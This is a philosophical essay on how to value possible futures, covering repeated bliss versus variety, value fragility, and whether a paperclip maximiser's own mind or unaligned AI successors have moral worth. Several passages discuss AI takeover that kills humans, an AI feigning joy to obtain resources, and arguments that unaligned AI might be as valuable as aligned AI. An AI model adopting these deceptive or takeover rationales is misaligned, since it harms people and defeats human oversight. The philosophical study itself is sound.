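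Suppose three very different people have welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. If we raise the first two to 10 and leave them as different as they were, the world is better, by Pareto. If we then replace all three people with copies of the one who started at 10, everyone is still at 10, so the world is just as good, by Anonymity. A world with the three copies must therefore be better than the original world with three different people.

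### Whether copies add up

Repeating one blissful experience can rival a flourishing civilisation in value only if a second copy of the experience adds something to the first. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He called the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and argued for Duplication.

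Bostrom argued that if Unification is true, copying a brain in agony doesn't add any agony, so the pain gives us no reason not to copy it. He found it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of their brain state exists somewhere else. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as he thought likely, because every possible brain state would then almost certainly occur somewhere whatever we did. On Unification, we could then never cause any pain or pleasure.

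Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagined you lying unconscious next to your duplicate while the two of you exchange your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concluded that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replied that there are two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter.

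A better reply to Bostrom is that we can't always count copies. In his own example, a computer made of copper wires runs a conscious mind. Someone splits every wire lengthwise, slides a thin sheet of insulation into the gap and pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers running the same mind. Bostrom thought the second stream of experience arises when the insulation goes in, because the halves can then respond separately to different inputs. But the insulation might leak, and he accepted that in some such cases there could be a fractional number of experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, argue that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* sets out an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies isn't well defined and so can't matter.

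That last step goes too far, because two computers in different galaxies clearly count as two, although leaky insulation does make some cases hard to count. Most of the copies in repeated bliss would be far apart.

A second, identical experience could exist and still be worth less than the first. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case in which all humans live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in different places without communicating. If 99 of them stop, the universe has lost nothing according to Unification. Someone who accepts Duplication will think it has lost a great deal, but they can still consider it a bigger loss if the last one stops too, because nothing like it would then remain.

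Unification, the view that exact copies of an experience add no value, does little to favour a varied civilisation. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill points out that if every distinct experience still counts in full, we could make each one distinct by changing the shade of some object in the background. The best future would then contain a vast number of almost identical moments, which isn't what people usually mean by variety.

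### Whether variety matters for its own sake

MacAskill thinks variety matters in itself. He asks us to imagine a moment of falling in love, or of creative insight, that is better than anything humans have experienced. It never happens, because some other moment is very slightly better and the universe repeats that one instead. To him this feels like a tremendous loss. He also argues that most of us, if offered an enormously long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even with a guarantee of never getting bored.

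Elliott Thornley objected that making a world of copies more varied makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. *The Reified Referent* also denies that a change can improve a world if no individual gains from it. MacAskill answers that the same objection would rule out any value in nature or art beyond what they do for people, and that it would also apply to the moments within a life. If I spend Tuesday on something less than the best possible experience, my Tuesday is worse than it could have been, but my life as a whole may be richer.

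The comparison with a single life is weaker than it looks, because someone who chooses a varied life lives through all of it, whereas nobody lives through every life in a varied civilisation. MacAskill suggests, as a poetic way of putting it, that morally speaking we may all be living one life. Anyone who doesn't accept this has to say that variety is good for the world without being good for anybody in it, as Moore had to say about unseen mountains.

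Other people argue for something like variety by appealing to what makes each person's life good, rather than to the good of the world as a whole. If friendship is part of a good life, and it takes two different people to be friends, then everyone in a universe of clones is missing something. But a reader of MacAskill's reply pointed out that we could still copy a whole happy planet repeatedly, friendships included, and didn't find that obviously worse than a more varied universe.

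MacAskill's own theory, the Saturation View, makes each further experience of a similar kind worth a little less. In a stripped-down version, $x$ units of happiness of one kind are worth

$$\frac{x}{x+1},$$

which can approach 1 but never reach it. A hundred units of a single kind are then worth about 0.99, while ten units of each of ten kinds are worth about 9.1 altogether. (The full theory also takes account of how similar the kinds are, and the value falls off much more slowly at first, so two blissful clones are a lot better than one.)

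On this view the curios are worth nothing, because only happiness counts and variety just affects how much it counts. That fits the feeling that both halves of Christiano's description matter together. MacAskill says he chose some features of the theory because they avoid conclusions he finds unacceptable, so this result isn't independent evidence that variety matters. The theory can also imply that many different tortures are worse than the same amount of suffering from one kind. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this implication and says a different version of the theory could avoid it.

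### What happens if one part of human value is missing

In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky made the much bolder claim that unless the future inherits human morals in detail, including the standards we use to revise them, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thought a worthwhile future could include strange beings pursuing pleasures he couldn't understand, but that it would come about only if somebody's values aimed at it.

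Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one thing. An AI that had nearly all our values but lacked boredom might find the best experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings of discovery and love but not care whether anyone had really discovered or loved anything. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, although he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.

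The first example leads to repeated bliss, and the third resembles the curios because its discoveries may be varied but nobody experiences them. Yudkowsky therefore placed both nearer to paperclips than to flourishing. Many theories agree with him about the unconscious discoverer, but a classical utilitarian would say almost the opposite about the blissful AI.

Yudkowsky also explained why an AI might not get bored. Any sensible agent explores to find out what works, but most possible agents would then settle on the best option and repeat it. Humans go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which he attributed to a quirk of evolution. An AI without this desire would have no more reason to acquire it than a paperclip maximiser has to change its goal.

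In his essay "An Even Deeper Atheism", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted, following Katja Grace, that these examples are quite specific ways of getting human values slightly wrong, and he looked for a more general argument. The best one he found is that two goals can favour the same actions in familiar cases but different ones in extreme cases. Utilitarians and religious traditionalists both favour giving to charity, for example, but they would do very different things with a galaxy. If an AI searches every possible arrangement of matter for the one that best satisfies its goal, the fact that its goal and ours agreed about charity is little evidence that we would like the result.

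Carlsmith didn't think this argument was airtight, and he pointed out that it applies to humans too. Some of his friends would endorse a universe of repeated bliss, so if one missing value is enough to ruin the future, they are in effect paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might be paperclip maximisers to each other. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you can trust only yourself, and only until you read a book that changes your mind. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people would create a future far better than paperclips. If he is right, the future can still be valuable despite at least some differences in people's values, and we have to find out which ones.

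### An estimate of about one in three

The essay "Varieties of Doom" estimates how likely AI successors are to have what matters. It starts from a future Yudkowsky described in an interview, in which conscious beings care about each other and have fun, and splits that description into parts.

| Would AI successors... | Estimate |
|---|---|
| be conscious? | 0.8 |
| have others like them to care about? | 0.9 |
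| care about each other? | 0.99 |
| get bored? | 0.9 |
| avoid tampering with their own reward signals? | 0.8 |
| keep seeking out new things to learn? | 0.9 |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 0.46. The essay lowers this to one third because the list surely leaves something out. It also gives a 0.5 chance that the AIs would feel they have a will of their own, but leaves this seventh estimate out of the product because a future could be valuable without that feeling.

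The essay's argument about boredom directly challenges Yudkowsky's. A system that predicts the next word from the previous ones can get stuck, because each repetition makes another more likely. Any useful AI therefore needs some way to break out of loops, and human boredom may be the same mechanism over longer periods. This is plausible as engineering, but it doesn't show that an AI would have the kind of boredom Yudkowsky wanted. An AI that never gets stuck on a word could still make identical paperclips for a billion years. The essay accepts that we wouldn't value every form of boredom, which is partly why its figure isn't higher than 0.9.

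One of two objections readers raised in the comments was that we can only multiply the numbers if the factors are independent. They probably aren't, since an AI designed very differently from a human brain might lack several of these traits at once. If we treat each of the six estimates as the chance that an AI has that one trait, the chance that it has all six could be anywhere from 0.29, if no AI lacks more than one, to 0.8, if the failures overlap as much as possible. So 0.46 is a reasonable guess within a wide range.

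The objection does more damage to another figure in the essay. To estimate the chance of the classic paperclip scenario, in which nothing of value survives, it multiplies the chances of *lacking* each trait:

$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.0000004 .$$

That is four in ten million, which is called a little extreme even in the essay. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the answer is 0.01, which is 25,000 times higher.

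The other objection was that the essay treats each trait as contributing a share of the value, whereas Yudkowsky thought we need all of them together. If he was right, a future that lacks even one of the six traits is nearly worthless. The chance of lacking at least one is $1 - 0.46 = 0.54$ on the essay's own numbers, or two thirds after the adjustment. The same six estimates can therefore imply either a negligible chance of a nearly worthless future or a chance above one half, depending on whether every trait is needed.

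### How narrow the target is

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, discusses a similar choice between adding and multiplying. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve a value of 1, and calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5. It then supposes that a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1.

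With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on every one is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so it just qualifies. If one score falls to 0.1, the value drops to about 0.07, even though the average score is still 0.74. If all five scores are random, they average 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5 \approx 0.03 .$$

On this model, a universe of happy, free clones could fall far short of what was possible, and so could one of diverse, happy drones engineered to serve.

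The model illustrates fragility but doesn't prove it, because multiplying the factors already assumes that one bad score can remove most of an outcome's value. Multiplication seems right for consciousness, since most theories give little or no value to any universe without it. It is less clearly right for diversity, because a classical utilitarian would leave that factor out and the Saturation View would still give a universe of clones some value.

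If variety does matter, though, the range of very good futures may be even narrower than it looks. MacAskill points out that a future could be full of joyful, very diverse lives and still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because those lives were all human or inspired by humans. It might lack the stranger kinds of minds that AIs or aliens could have. Someone who prefers flourishing because it is varied therefore has a reason to want it to include some inhuman minds.

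An outcome can be a narrow target and still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

A future that falls far short of the best can also still have value. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren. Our own world, even without any of its suffering, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. This is where the recent work differs most from Yudkowsky's essay. He thought a future missing one value would contain almost nothing of worth, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill argue only that it could have a small fraction of the value we might have had. Unlike his claim, theirs allows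 that repeated bliss could be wonderful.

### Filling the universe with one's favourite pattern

The maximiser, nicknamed "Clippy", wants to cover the universe with paperclips, classical utilitarians would cover it with hedonium, and Yudkowsky would fill it with what he calls Fun. Carlsmith argues in "Being Nicer than Clippy" that these ambitions are uncomfortably alike. An all-powerful utilitarian could also find a better use for the atoms people are made of, so preferring a nicer pattern than paperclips isn't enough to make an agent safe to live with.

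Carlsmith illustrates what else we need by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, but they spend their own money on paperclips and keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, just as it tolerates people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Carlsmith argues that the maximiser is frightening mainly because it kills people and takes their things, and that it would be just as frightening if it did this for the sake of Fun.

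Carlsmith then imagines that the sect gradually and legally comes to own most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a very large garden to enjoy as they like, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He still calls this "a catastrophic waste of potential", so he continues to rank flourishing above paperclips. His criticism limits what we may do to get the future we prefer, and it applies to lovers of variety too. An AI that maximised variety might demolish one of two similar villages, with the villagers inside, to make room for something new.

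Some people go further than tolerance and think that an interesting AI civilisation would be worth having even if it shared none of our values. Yudkowsky's essay describes someone who can easily imagine a galaxy of agents quite unlike us, absorbed in their own goals, and who doesn't want to tie the future to human prejudices. "Varieties of Doom" is more cautious. It values a universe colonised by AI successors with a temperament close to ours at 70% of what we could have achieved ourselves, but calls it an atrocity to bring this about deliberately at the cost of human lives.

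Yudkowsky replied that admiring strange minds is itself a human value. If nothing in the future shares it, nothing will work to make the future strange and wonderful, and we should expect paperclips instead. He was right that we judge the AI civilisation by our own standards, since we have no others. But it doesn't follow that only goals inherited from us could meet those standards, because evolution produced us without having any goal of making something wonderful.

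One reader of the 2009 essay argued that a dull universe is likely only if a single AI gains an overwhelming advantage, since many competitors couldn't each pursue one simple goal so relentlessly. Another asked how a maximiser that had mastered fusion, space travel and dismantling planets could be dull. Competition and clever engineering make a universe complicated, but they don't necessarily produce anyone who is glad to be in it. A third reader imagined paperclip maximisers from several galaxies, each with a slightly different notion of what a paperclip is, and thought the result might be quite interesting. If none of the maximisers is conscious, that universe contains only slightly varied objects and nobody who could find them interesting.

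## Whether the paperclip maximiser's own mind counts

The paperclip universe may still contain one mind after everyone else is dead, and that mind has got nearly everything it wanted. If its life goes well, perhaps the universe isn't worthless. DataPacRat's 2013 question isolates this possibility, because the AI's survival is the only difference between the two futures. One participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* argued that the AI could have an acceptable life according to several theories of welfare, so someone unsure which theory is right should give its existence some value. Asked by another participant whether they seriously believed this, they said yes. Setting aside its effects on others, they thought the AI was better than nothing but far from the best use of the same resources.

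A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. The main candidates are pleasure, getting what one wants, and having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit a person whether or not they want them. Lists of such goods often include achievement, but the participant listed it separately. How well the maximiser's life could go varies a lot between theories.

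### Pleasure and reward signals

If only pleasure and pain matter, the maximiser's mind adds value only if it is conscious and being conscious feels good. Consciousness alone may not be enough for a mind to count. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen discussed a creature with no thoughts, emotions or desires, whose only experience is an occasional faint feeling of brightness. He was inclined to think it has no more claim on us than an otherwise identical organism that experiences nothing.

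The definition of a maximiser doesn't require it to feel pleasure. The 2013 participant thought that whether it did would depend on which design was best for producing paperclips, and allowed that the best design might or might not include pleasure. Animals may need pleasure and pain to drive them towards food and away from fire, but a machine that can predict the results of its actions might not need those feelings.

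The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that consciousness would probably arise anyway. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each line, it may be a common result of building a sophisticated mind. A critic replied that animals evolved under a constraint that AI doesn't share, since an animal has to learn and act with the same brain. Usually, a separate procedure trains a neural network by measuring its error and adjusting the network. The network never receives the error as an input, so it may have no use for anything like pain. The critic put the chance that an explanation of this kind is right at about 20%, but said the number was made up.

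*Morally valuable post-human futures?* disputes the idea that a paperclip maximiser would enjoy making paperclips just because its reward function, the rule that scores how well it is doing, gives a high score. If a high score were enough for happiness, a successful maximiser would be extremely happy. But hardly anyone would care which way an electrical switch pointed, even if its two positions were labelled "pleasure" and "pain".

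The switch example shows that a reward signal isn't enough for happiness, but not that a more complicated system with a reward signal feels nothing. Exchanging the labels on the switch wouldn't change how it works, whereas reversing the maximiser's scores would make it start destroying paperclips. A defender of machine pleasure can say that the switch lacks scores like these, which affect what the maximiser remembers, plans and does.

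The essay's solution is to value other minds only as far as their experience resembles human experience. A commenter objected that a species without love or humour could use the same rule to dismiss ours, and suggested looking for other evidence, as we do with rats. Stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain probably feels good to the rat, because similar activity occurs in happy humans and because the rat acts as if it wants more. For the maximiser we have only behavioural evidence, which is very weak because the machine would pursue paperclips whether or not it enjoyed them.

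Researchers have a similar difficulty with real systems. *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a post on the blog The Posthumanist (2026), describes a paper in which the Center for AI Safety and academic collaborators found "functional" pleasure and pain in AI models, meaning positive and negative internal states that affect how the models behave. The blog treats these as real pleasure and pain, but a state can have the function of pain without anybody feeling it. A company can also train a model to report distress or not to report it. Xiao (2026) argues that tests of AI welfare are unreliable, whether they use a model's behaviour or its internal mechanisms, because people engineer the system and its evaluation together.

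A maximiser would be an even less trustworthy subject. It might pretend to feel joy if this made people more willing to give it iron. It might even make itself capable of real joy for the same reason. But once people were gone, it would have no reason to spend energy on being happy.

### Satisfied and frustrated desires

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. The maximiser seems ideally placed to have a good life, since it has a single desire and enormous power to fulfil it. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be conscious to have welfare. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini doubt that welfare requires consciousness, and have argued that the technology to create AI systems with welfare may already exist. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, thinks they reject the pleasure theory too soon,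 but grants for the sake of argument that the other theories seem to apply to systems without consciousness.

In a related proposal, Sebo and colleagues suggest that sophisticated planning and pursuit of goals might entitle an AI to moral consideration even if it experiences nothing. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* objects that a being has welfare only if outcomes can be better or worse *for* it. If the maximiser feels nothing when it loses a paperclip, it is hard to see how the loss is bad for it.

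A defender of desire theories can point out that people care about much more than their own experiences. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* gives the examples of their children's welfare and being remembered after death. If a woman's son is secretly miserable, something she cares about has gone wrong even if she never finds out. This is a good reason to think that fulfilling a desire can matter even when the person doesn't feel it. But the mother can feel other things, so her case doesn't settle whether a being that never feels anything can have welfare.

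Carlsmith is more open than most to respecting agents that may not be conscious. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is sound enough to base so much of our ethics on, and imagines aliens who decide that humans don't count because our minds lack some detail of theirs. He admits that anyone who doesn't require consciousness has to explain why thermostats don't count too. His tentative answer relies on how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have been good to cooperate with in other circumstances. But he is discussing how to treat agents we live alongside. We could owe an unconscious maximiser some respect on these grounds without its existence making the universe better.

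Even if its desires do count, some of them will go unfulfilled. A 2013 participant pointed out that a maximiser might convert everything it can reach and still want paperclips in places it can't. Suppose it manages to convert a fraction $r$ of all the matter it would like to convert, and that a frustrated desire for a paperclip is exactly as bad as a satisfied one is good. The balance, as a share of the total, is

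$$r - (1-r) = 2r - 1,$$

which is negative unless the maximiser gets at least half of what it wants. If the universe is far larger than the part it can reach, its life comes out much worse than nothing.

This sum treats the maximiser as having a separate desire for each possible paperclip. But under Yudkowsky's formula it only prefers a larger total $U$ to a smaller one, and it would make the same choices if it maximised $U - c$ for any constant $c$. Its desire therefore doesn't determine where zero lies, or which outcomes count as successes. If $c$ is zero, every paperclip adds to a positive score, but if $c$ is the total from converting all the matter in existence, even the best possible outcome scores only zero.

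One way to set the zero point is to compare the result with what would have happened if the machine had never acted. By that measure, the maximiser has done very well. Someone who thinks that only frustration counts, and that satisfying a desire merely removes a problem, will still consider the maximiser's existence worse than nothing. But this person would also have to prefer an empty universe to a paradise where someone gets a single unwanted paper cut.

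*A framework for assessing AI welfare risk* includes unattainable preferences among the things that could make an AI's life go badly. A being can reduce this problem by gaining more control over the world or by changing what it wants. People usually get used to not having what they can't get. The maximiser is extremely good at gaining control, but it won't change its goal because it has no reason to.

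The maximiser also has no desire to survive for its own sake. One participant wondered whether it would eventually kill itself to turn its own processors into paperclips. If it did, any pleasure it felt would end, and most of the future would contain no mind. On a desire theory that counts what happens after death, the remaining paperclips might still benefit the machine that made them.

### Knowledge, achievement and a worthless aim

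The maximiser would do well on some of the goods philosophers call objective. It would have to understand physics better than any human, so it would know a great deal, if accurate models in an unconscious machine count as knowledge. The participant who defended the maximiser in 2013 added that maximisers can sense, learn, grow and reproduce.

The maximiser would do badly on friendship. It could run a million copies of itself that never quarrelled, but any of them would dismantle any other to make paperclips from its metal. Appreciating beauty seems to require caring about beauty, and the maximiser doesn't. Even its knowledge seems less valuable as part of a good life, because it has no interest in knowing anything for its own sake. It would erase its best theory if doing so freed material for one more paperclip and didn't reduce the number it could make later.

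The maximiser's achievements may be the best reason to think its mind counts. Another participant chose to let the AI live because it would have to solve many interesting and difficult problems, which the participant saw as triumphs they would like a descendant of humanity to achieve. Turning a galaxy into paperclips would be an extraordinary achievement if skill and difficulty are all that matter. But if the aim must also be worthwhile, the maximiser would have achieved little, like a person who spends fifty years counting blades of grass without making a mistake.

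A participant who thought the aim mattered called the maximiser's existence "a life not worth living". They found an AI obsessed with paperclips about as repugnant as a cow that wants to be eaten, though they thought the AI and the cow would both be worse off without their desires. When asked if they meant that the AI was mistaken about its own life, they replied that they were judging by their own standards, and that the AI's opinion mattered to them, "but not all that much". They judged such a life by whether they would enjoy living it, allowing for any mental changes they would be okay with.

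This test is biased against unfamiliar minds, because someone who wouldn't agree to become a paperclip enthusiast can't use it to find out how good a paperclip enthusiast's life is. By the same test, an atheist who would hate to become a nun could rate a happy nun's life poorly. The questioner also asked whether a single ultimate goal rules out a rich set of lesser ones. A maximiser has to care about telescopes, alloys and the behaviour of dying stars, at least as a means to making paperclips, so its daily work might resemble a scientist's.

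In another reply, the writer said sarcastically that this must be why they, who love chocolate ice cream, refuse to buy vanilla or strawberry for their friends. The critic called this a straw man and suggested imagining a friend who asks for cocaine instead. Cocaine is a poor comparison because we refuse it mainly to protect other things the friend cares about, such as their health. The maximiser has no other interests for paperclips to damage. The ice cream reply is convincing if the AI really enjoys its paperclips. If it enjoys nothing, it isn't like a friend with different tastes, and a defender has to rely on one of the other theories.

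### Adding up the theories

Some invented scores show how the argument from moral uncertainty works. An empty universe scores 0. We assume the maximiser is unconscious, so it also scores 0 on the pleasure theory. We give it credit for its knowledge and skill and ignore its frustrated desires in the optimistic scores, but count those desires against it and give no credit for knowledge or skill in the pessimistic ones.

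| Theory | Confidence in the theory | Hopeful score | Gloomy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfied desire | 30% | 10 | −10 |
| Objective goods | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Achievement | 10% | 5 | 0 |

Multiplying each score by the confidence and adding the results gives the maximiser a value of 3.9 on the optimistic scores and −3 on the pessimistic ones. The 2013 argument therefore works only if the theories that don't assign the AI positive value assign it zero. Frustrated desires could reverse the result, as could suffering in the machine's subsystems. The calculation also assumes that points of pleasure and achievement are comparable, which nobody knows how to establish.

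A small positive value can become a large one if the maximiser copies itself. If each copy adds 3.9 and a flourishing civilisation is worth a million, about 256,000 copies would be worth as much as the civilisation. One participant was tempted to let the AI die because otherwise somebody would use the "Axiom of Transitivity" to prove that enough paperclip maximisers are worth more than some humans.

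Disliking that conclusion is a weak reason to think that a single maximiser is worthless. It is easier to deny that every copy adds the same amount of value. On MacAskill's Saturation View, each further mind of the same kind adds less. Copies that share their memories and carry out one plan may also be parts of a single mind. On a desire theory, counting each copy in full has the strange result that switching on a second copy would double the welfare from the existing paperclips, even if no more were made, because both copies want the same ones.

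### Caring about an AI and wanting it to succeed

In his 2018 post, Christiano distinguished two properties an AI might have. It might be a moral patient, for example by being able to suffer in a way that matters morally, and it might have preferences we think it would be morally good to satisfy. He thought the two were related only in a complex and subtle way, and that for the long-run future we should mostly care about the second.

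Whether something is a moral patient is a separate question from whether we want it to achieve its goals. An unconscious machine that works only to create happy lives isn't a moral patient, but we would be glad to see it succeed, while a conscious paperclip maximiser is a patient whose success we might deplore. Similarly, we should care if a torturer suffers, but we shouldn't help him with his plans.

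Sympathy for a conscious maximiser is a reason not to torment it, and perhaps to let it have some paperclips, but it isn't enough of a reason to give it every galaxy. The machine's experience may be only a tiny part of what happens in the universe, while its preferences determine the rest. When a commenter asked how much experience different futures would produce, Christiano answered that an AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experience. He also doubted that we would get much value by luck. If an AI wanted to fill the universe with some object, and the object turned out to be conscious, there probably still wouldn't be much good experience, because nobody would be trying to produce it.

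Christiano worried that compassionate people would confuse the two properties, especially once companies could design AIs to attract sympathy. He imagined an automated PepsiCo that was better than humans at seeming human, so that anybody who opposed it looked like a moral monster. He also acknowledged the opposite risk, that people would treat deserving creatures terribly.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) illustrate that risk with the story of Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers secretly test her, let her believe she has escaped, erase her memory and adjust her whenever she makes a choice they dislike. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, but add that this doesn't mean we should create wholly unaligned ones.

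Refusing to give an AI what it wants can harm it. According to MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, Moret (2025) argues that advanced AIs have a non-negligible chance of having welfare under all three main theories of it, and that restricting their behaviour could frustrate their desires, make them suffer and deprive them of autonomy. If a maximiser has welfare, keeping the galaxies from it may well be bad for it. The comparison should include any such harm, along with everything else somebody could do with the galaxies.

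A pure preference utilitarian can't accept Christiano's distinction in full, because they think that satisfying any preference is good in itself. If an AI's preferences count at all, then it is good to satisfy them unless this gets in the way of something better. Carlsmith rejects this view, partly because of what it implies about paperclip maximisers and sadists, but he gives other agents' preferences some weight. He thinks a person who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with no suffering and very little happiness, should mostly leave it alone. Even a preference utilitarian has little reason to give the universe to one maximiser when the same matter could support billions of beings whose wishes are easier to grant.

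### Barnett's case for unaligned AIs

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett argued that unaligned AIs might be about as valuable as aligned ones under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare. His example is a civilisation of conscious paperclip maximisers. He compared their goal with a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch. The watch has no moral importance of its own, but the person may be happy to get it, and an AI could be happy to get its paperclip.

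A total utilitarian doesn't care whether happy beings share human preferences. Barnett therefore thought that, on this view, aligning AI would make the future better only if it made conscious AIs more likely or led to the deliberate creation of more good lives. He doubted both. Aligned and unaligned AIs would have similar training, so he saw no clear reason for only the aligned ones to be conscious. Few humans are total utilitarians. People mostly create other conscious beings to use them, as they do with farm animals, and he expected them to spend the wealth from aligned AI largely on themselves. He concluded that alignment's value to a total utilitarian is very uncertain and could be close to zero, though he still considered it clearly good for people alive now.

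One critic replied that most of the value in the future won't come from ordinary consumption. Computers built to run excellent lives could produce far more welfare than the same computers doing useful work. Suppose a unit of matter used for this purpose yields $k$ units of welfare, while matter used for anything else yields 1 unit as a by-product. If aligned humans devote a fraction $f$ of the universe to good lives and unaligned AIs devote a fraction $g$, the aligned future is better by

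$$(f-g)(k-1).$$

If $k$ is 1,000, even a difference of one percentage point between $f$ and $g$ is worth about 10 units of welfare per unit of matter, ten times the ordinary by-product. The critic expected thoughtful humans to make $f$ larger than $g$. Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much when somebody pursues it selfishly, and that AIs could be more utilitarian than humans. The critic answered that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so they would fill much less of the universe with happiness.

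Another critic used a model with a million possible sets of values. If humanity holds 1,000 of them in equal shares, and yours is one, your values get a thousandth of the influence in an aligned future. If an unaligned AI's values are drawn at random from the million, the expected share for yours is only a millionth. Barnett objected that human values also change from one generation to the next, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. The critic agreed this was a concern, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs. The critic also thought that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI might lack.

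The disagreement is about how large $g$ would be for the AIs that people are likely to build. For a literal paperclip maximiser it is zero, because the machine never uses matter to create good lives for their own sake. Any happiness would have to be a by-product of its work, and finished paperclips produce none. Barnett's argument gives total utilitarians a reason to hope for some value from a busy civilisation of conscious AIs, but much less from a finished heap of paperclips. He and others also think that training AIs on human writing makes such a heap unlikely.

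## What a paperclip universe would prevent or cause

Even if the maximiser enjoys every paperclip, it may have taken the metal from somebody who would have used it better. An empty universe, by definition, has nobody like that. Extinction differs from an empty universe because it leaves the galaxies to anyone who comes later.

### Who else might use the galaxies

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, considered who might take humanity's place after extinction. Most disasters that killed every human would spare some other life on Earth, which would then have hundreds of millions of years to produce a second technological species. Aliens might also expand into our part of the universe. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought misaligned AI was one of the few causes of human extinction that might leave no life on Earth. A paperclip maximiser could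 therefore end the chance of a second technological species here almost at once, and keep aliens out as it spread.

Nobody knows how common aliens are. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord estimated the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, using a wide range of values for each uncertain factor, such as how often life begins on a suitable planet. After accounting for the fact that we haven't seen any aliens, they put that chance at between 39% and 85%. An AI from Earth could reach only about a twentieth of that volume, so there is less chance of an existing civilisation within its reach, though others could still evolve there later.

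Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) propose a more crowded universe to explain why humans appeared so early. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, and if intelligence depends on several very unlikely evolutionary steps, most intelligent species should appear long after us. They suggest that expanding civilisations will fill the universe before then, leaving no room for latecomers. In their model, these civilisations already control 40% to 50% of space, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If the model is right, the galaxies near us won't stay unused for long, whatever happens to humanity.

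Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025) have since argued that the evolutionary steps may not have been unlikely. Complex animals, for example, may have had to wait until the air had enough oxygen. Intelligence could then be common on planets like ours. But it would also be less clear that humans are early, so Hanson's model would have less to explain. All these estimates rely on very little data, because Earth is the only place where we know life arose.

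The aliens also have to do something good with the space. In another online discussion, somebody argued that an AI that kills us and then breaks down would be worse than one that survives, because the surviving AI's memory would preserve a record of humanity. A reader preferred the AI that breaks down, because aliens might then arise, turn out to be "decent people", and colonise the galaxy without losing it to an AI of their own. If each of these three has an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is one in eight. If the aliens lose control to a maximiser of their own, the galaxy could fill with their paperclips instead of ours.

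Still, aliens have some chance of controlling their AI, whereas in the paperclip universe we have already failed to control ours. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* concludes that if alien civilisations would do reasonably well, it becomes more important to stop a misaligned AI from spreading. The argument is for people who want to be impartial between species. To be impartial, someone who values music only because humans like it should also value whatever aliens like. Christiano was similarly sympathetic to aliens and thought a civilisation that arose the way ours did would be particularly likely to be a good successor.

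Brauner and Grosse-Holz were less hopeful about aliens, because they thought that what we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and human brains. They modelled this with two assumptions. Let $V_h$ and $D_h$ be the good and the bad that a human civilisation would create in space, and $V_n$ and $D_n$ the same for a non-human one. Then

$$\frac{V_n}{D_n} = r\,\frac{V_h}{D_h}, \qquad V_n + D_n = a\,(V_h + D_h),$$

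where $r$ and $a$ lie between 0 and 1. The non-human civilisation has a worse ratio of good to bad, and it creates less of anything we care about.

Suppose $r$ and $a$ are both one half. An optimist who expects humans to create 80 units of good and 20 of bad should expect about 33 and 17 from aliens, a net gain of about 17. A pessimist who expects 40 and 60 from humans should expect 12.5 and 37.5 from aliens, a net loss of 25. Brauner and Grosse-Holz inferred that pessimists have less reason to welcome human extinction than they might think, since somebody worse could take our place. If aliens would do more harm than good, an unconscious paperclip maximiser that kept them out would also make the universe better than extinction would, even if the paperclips were worthless.

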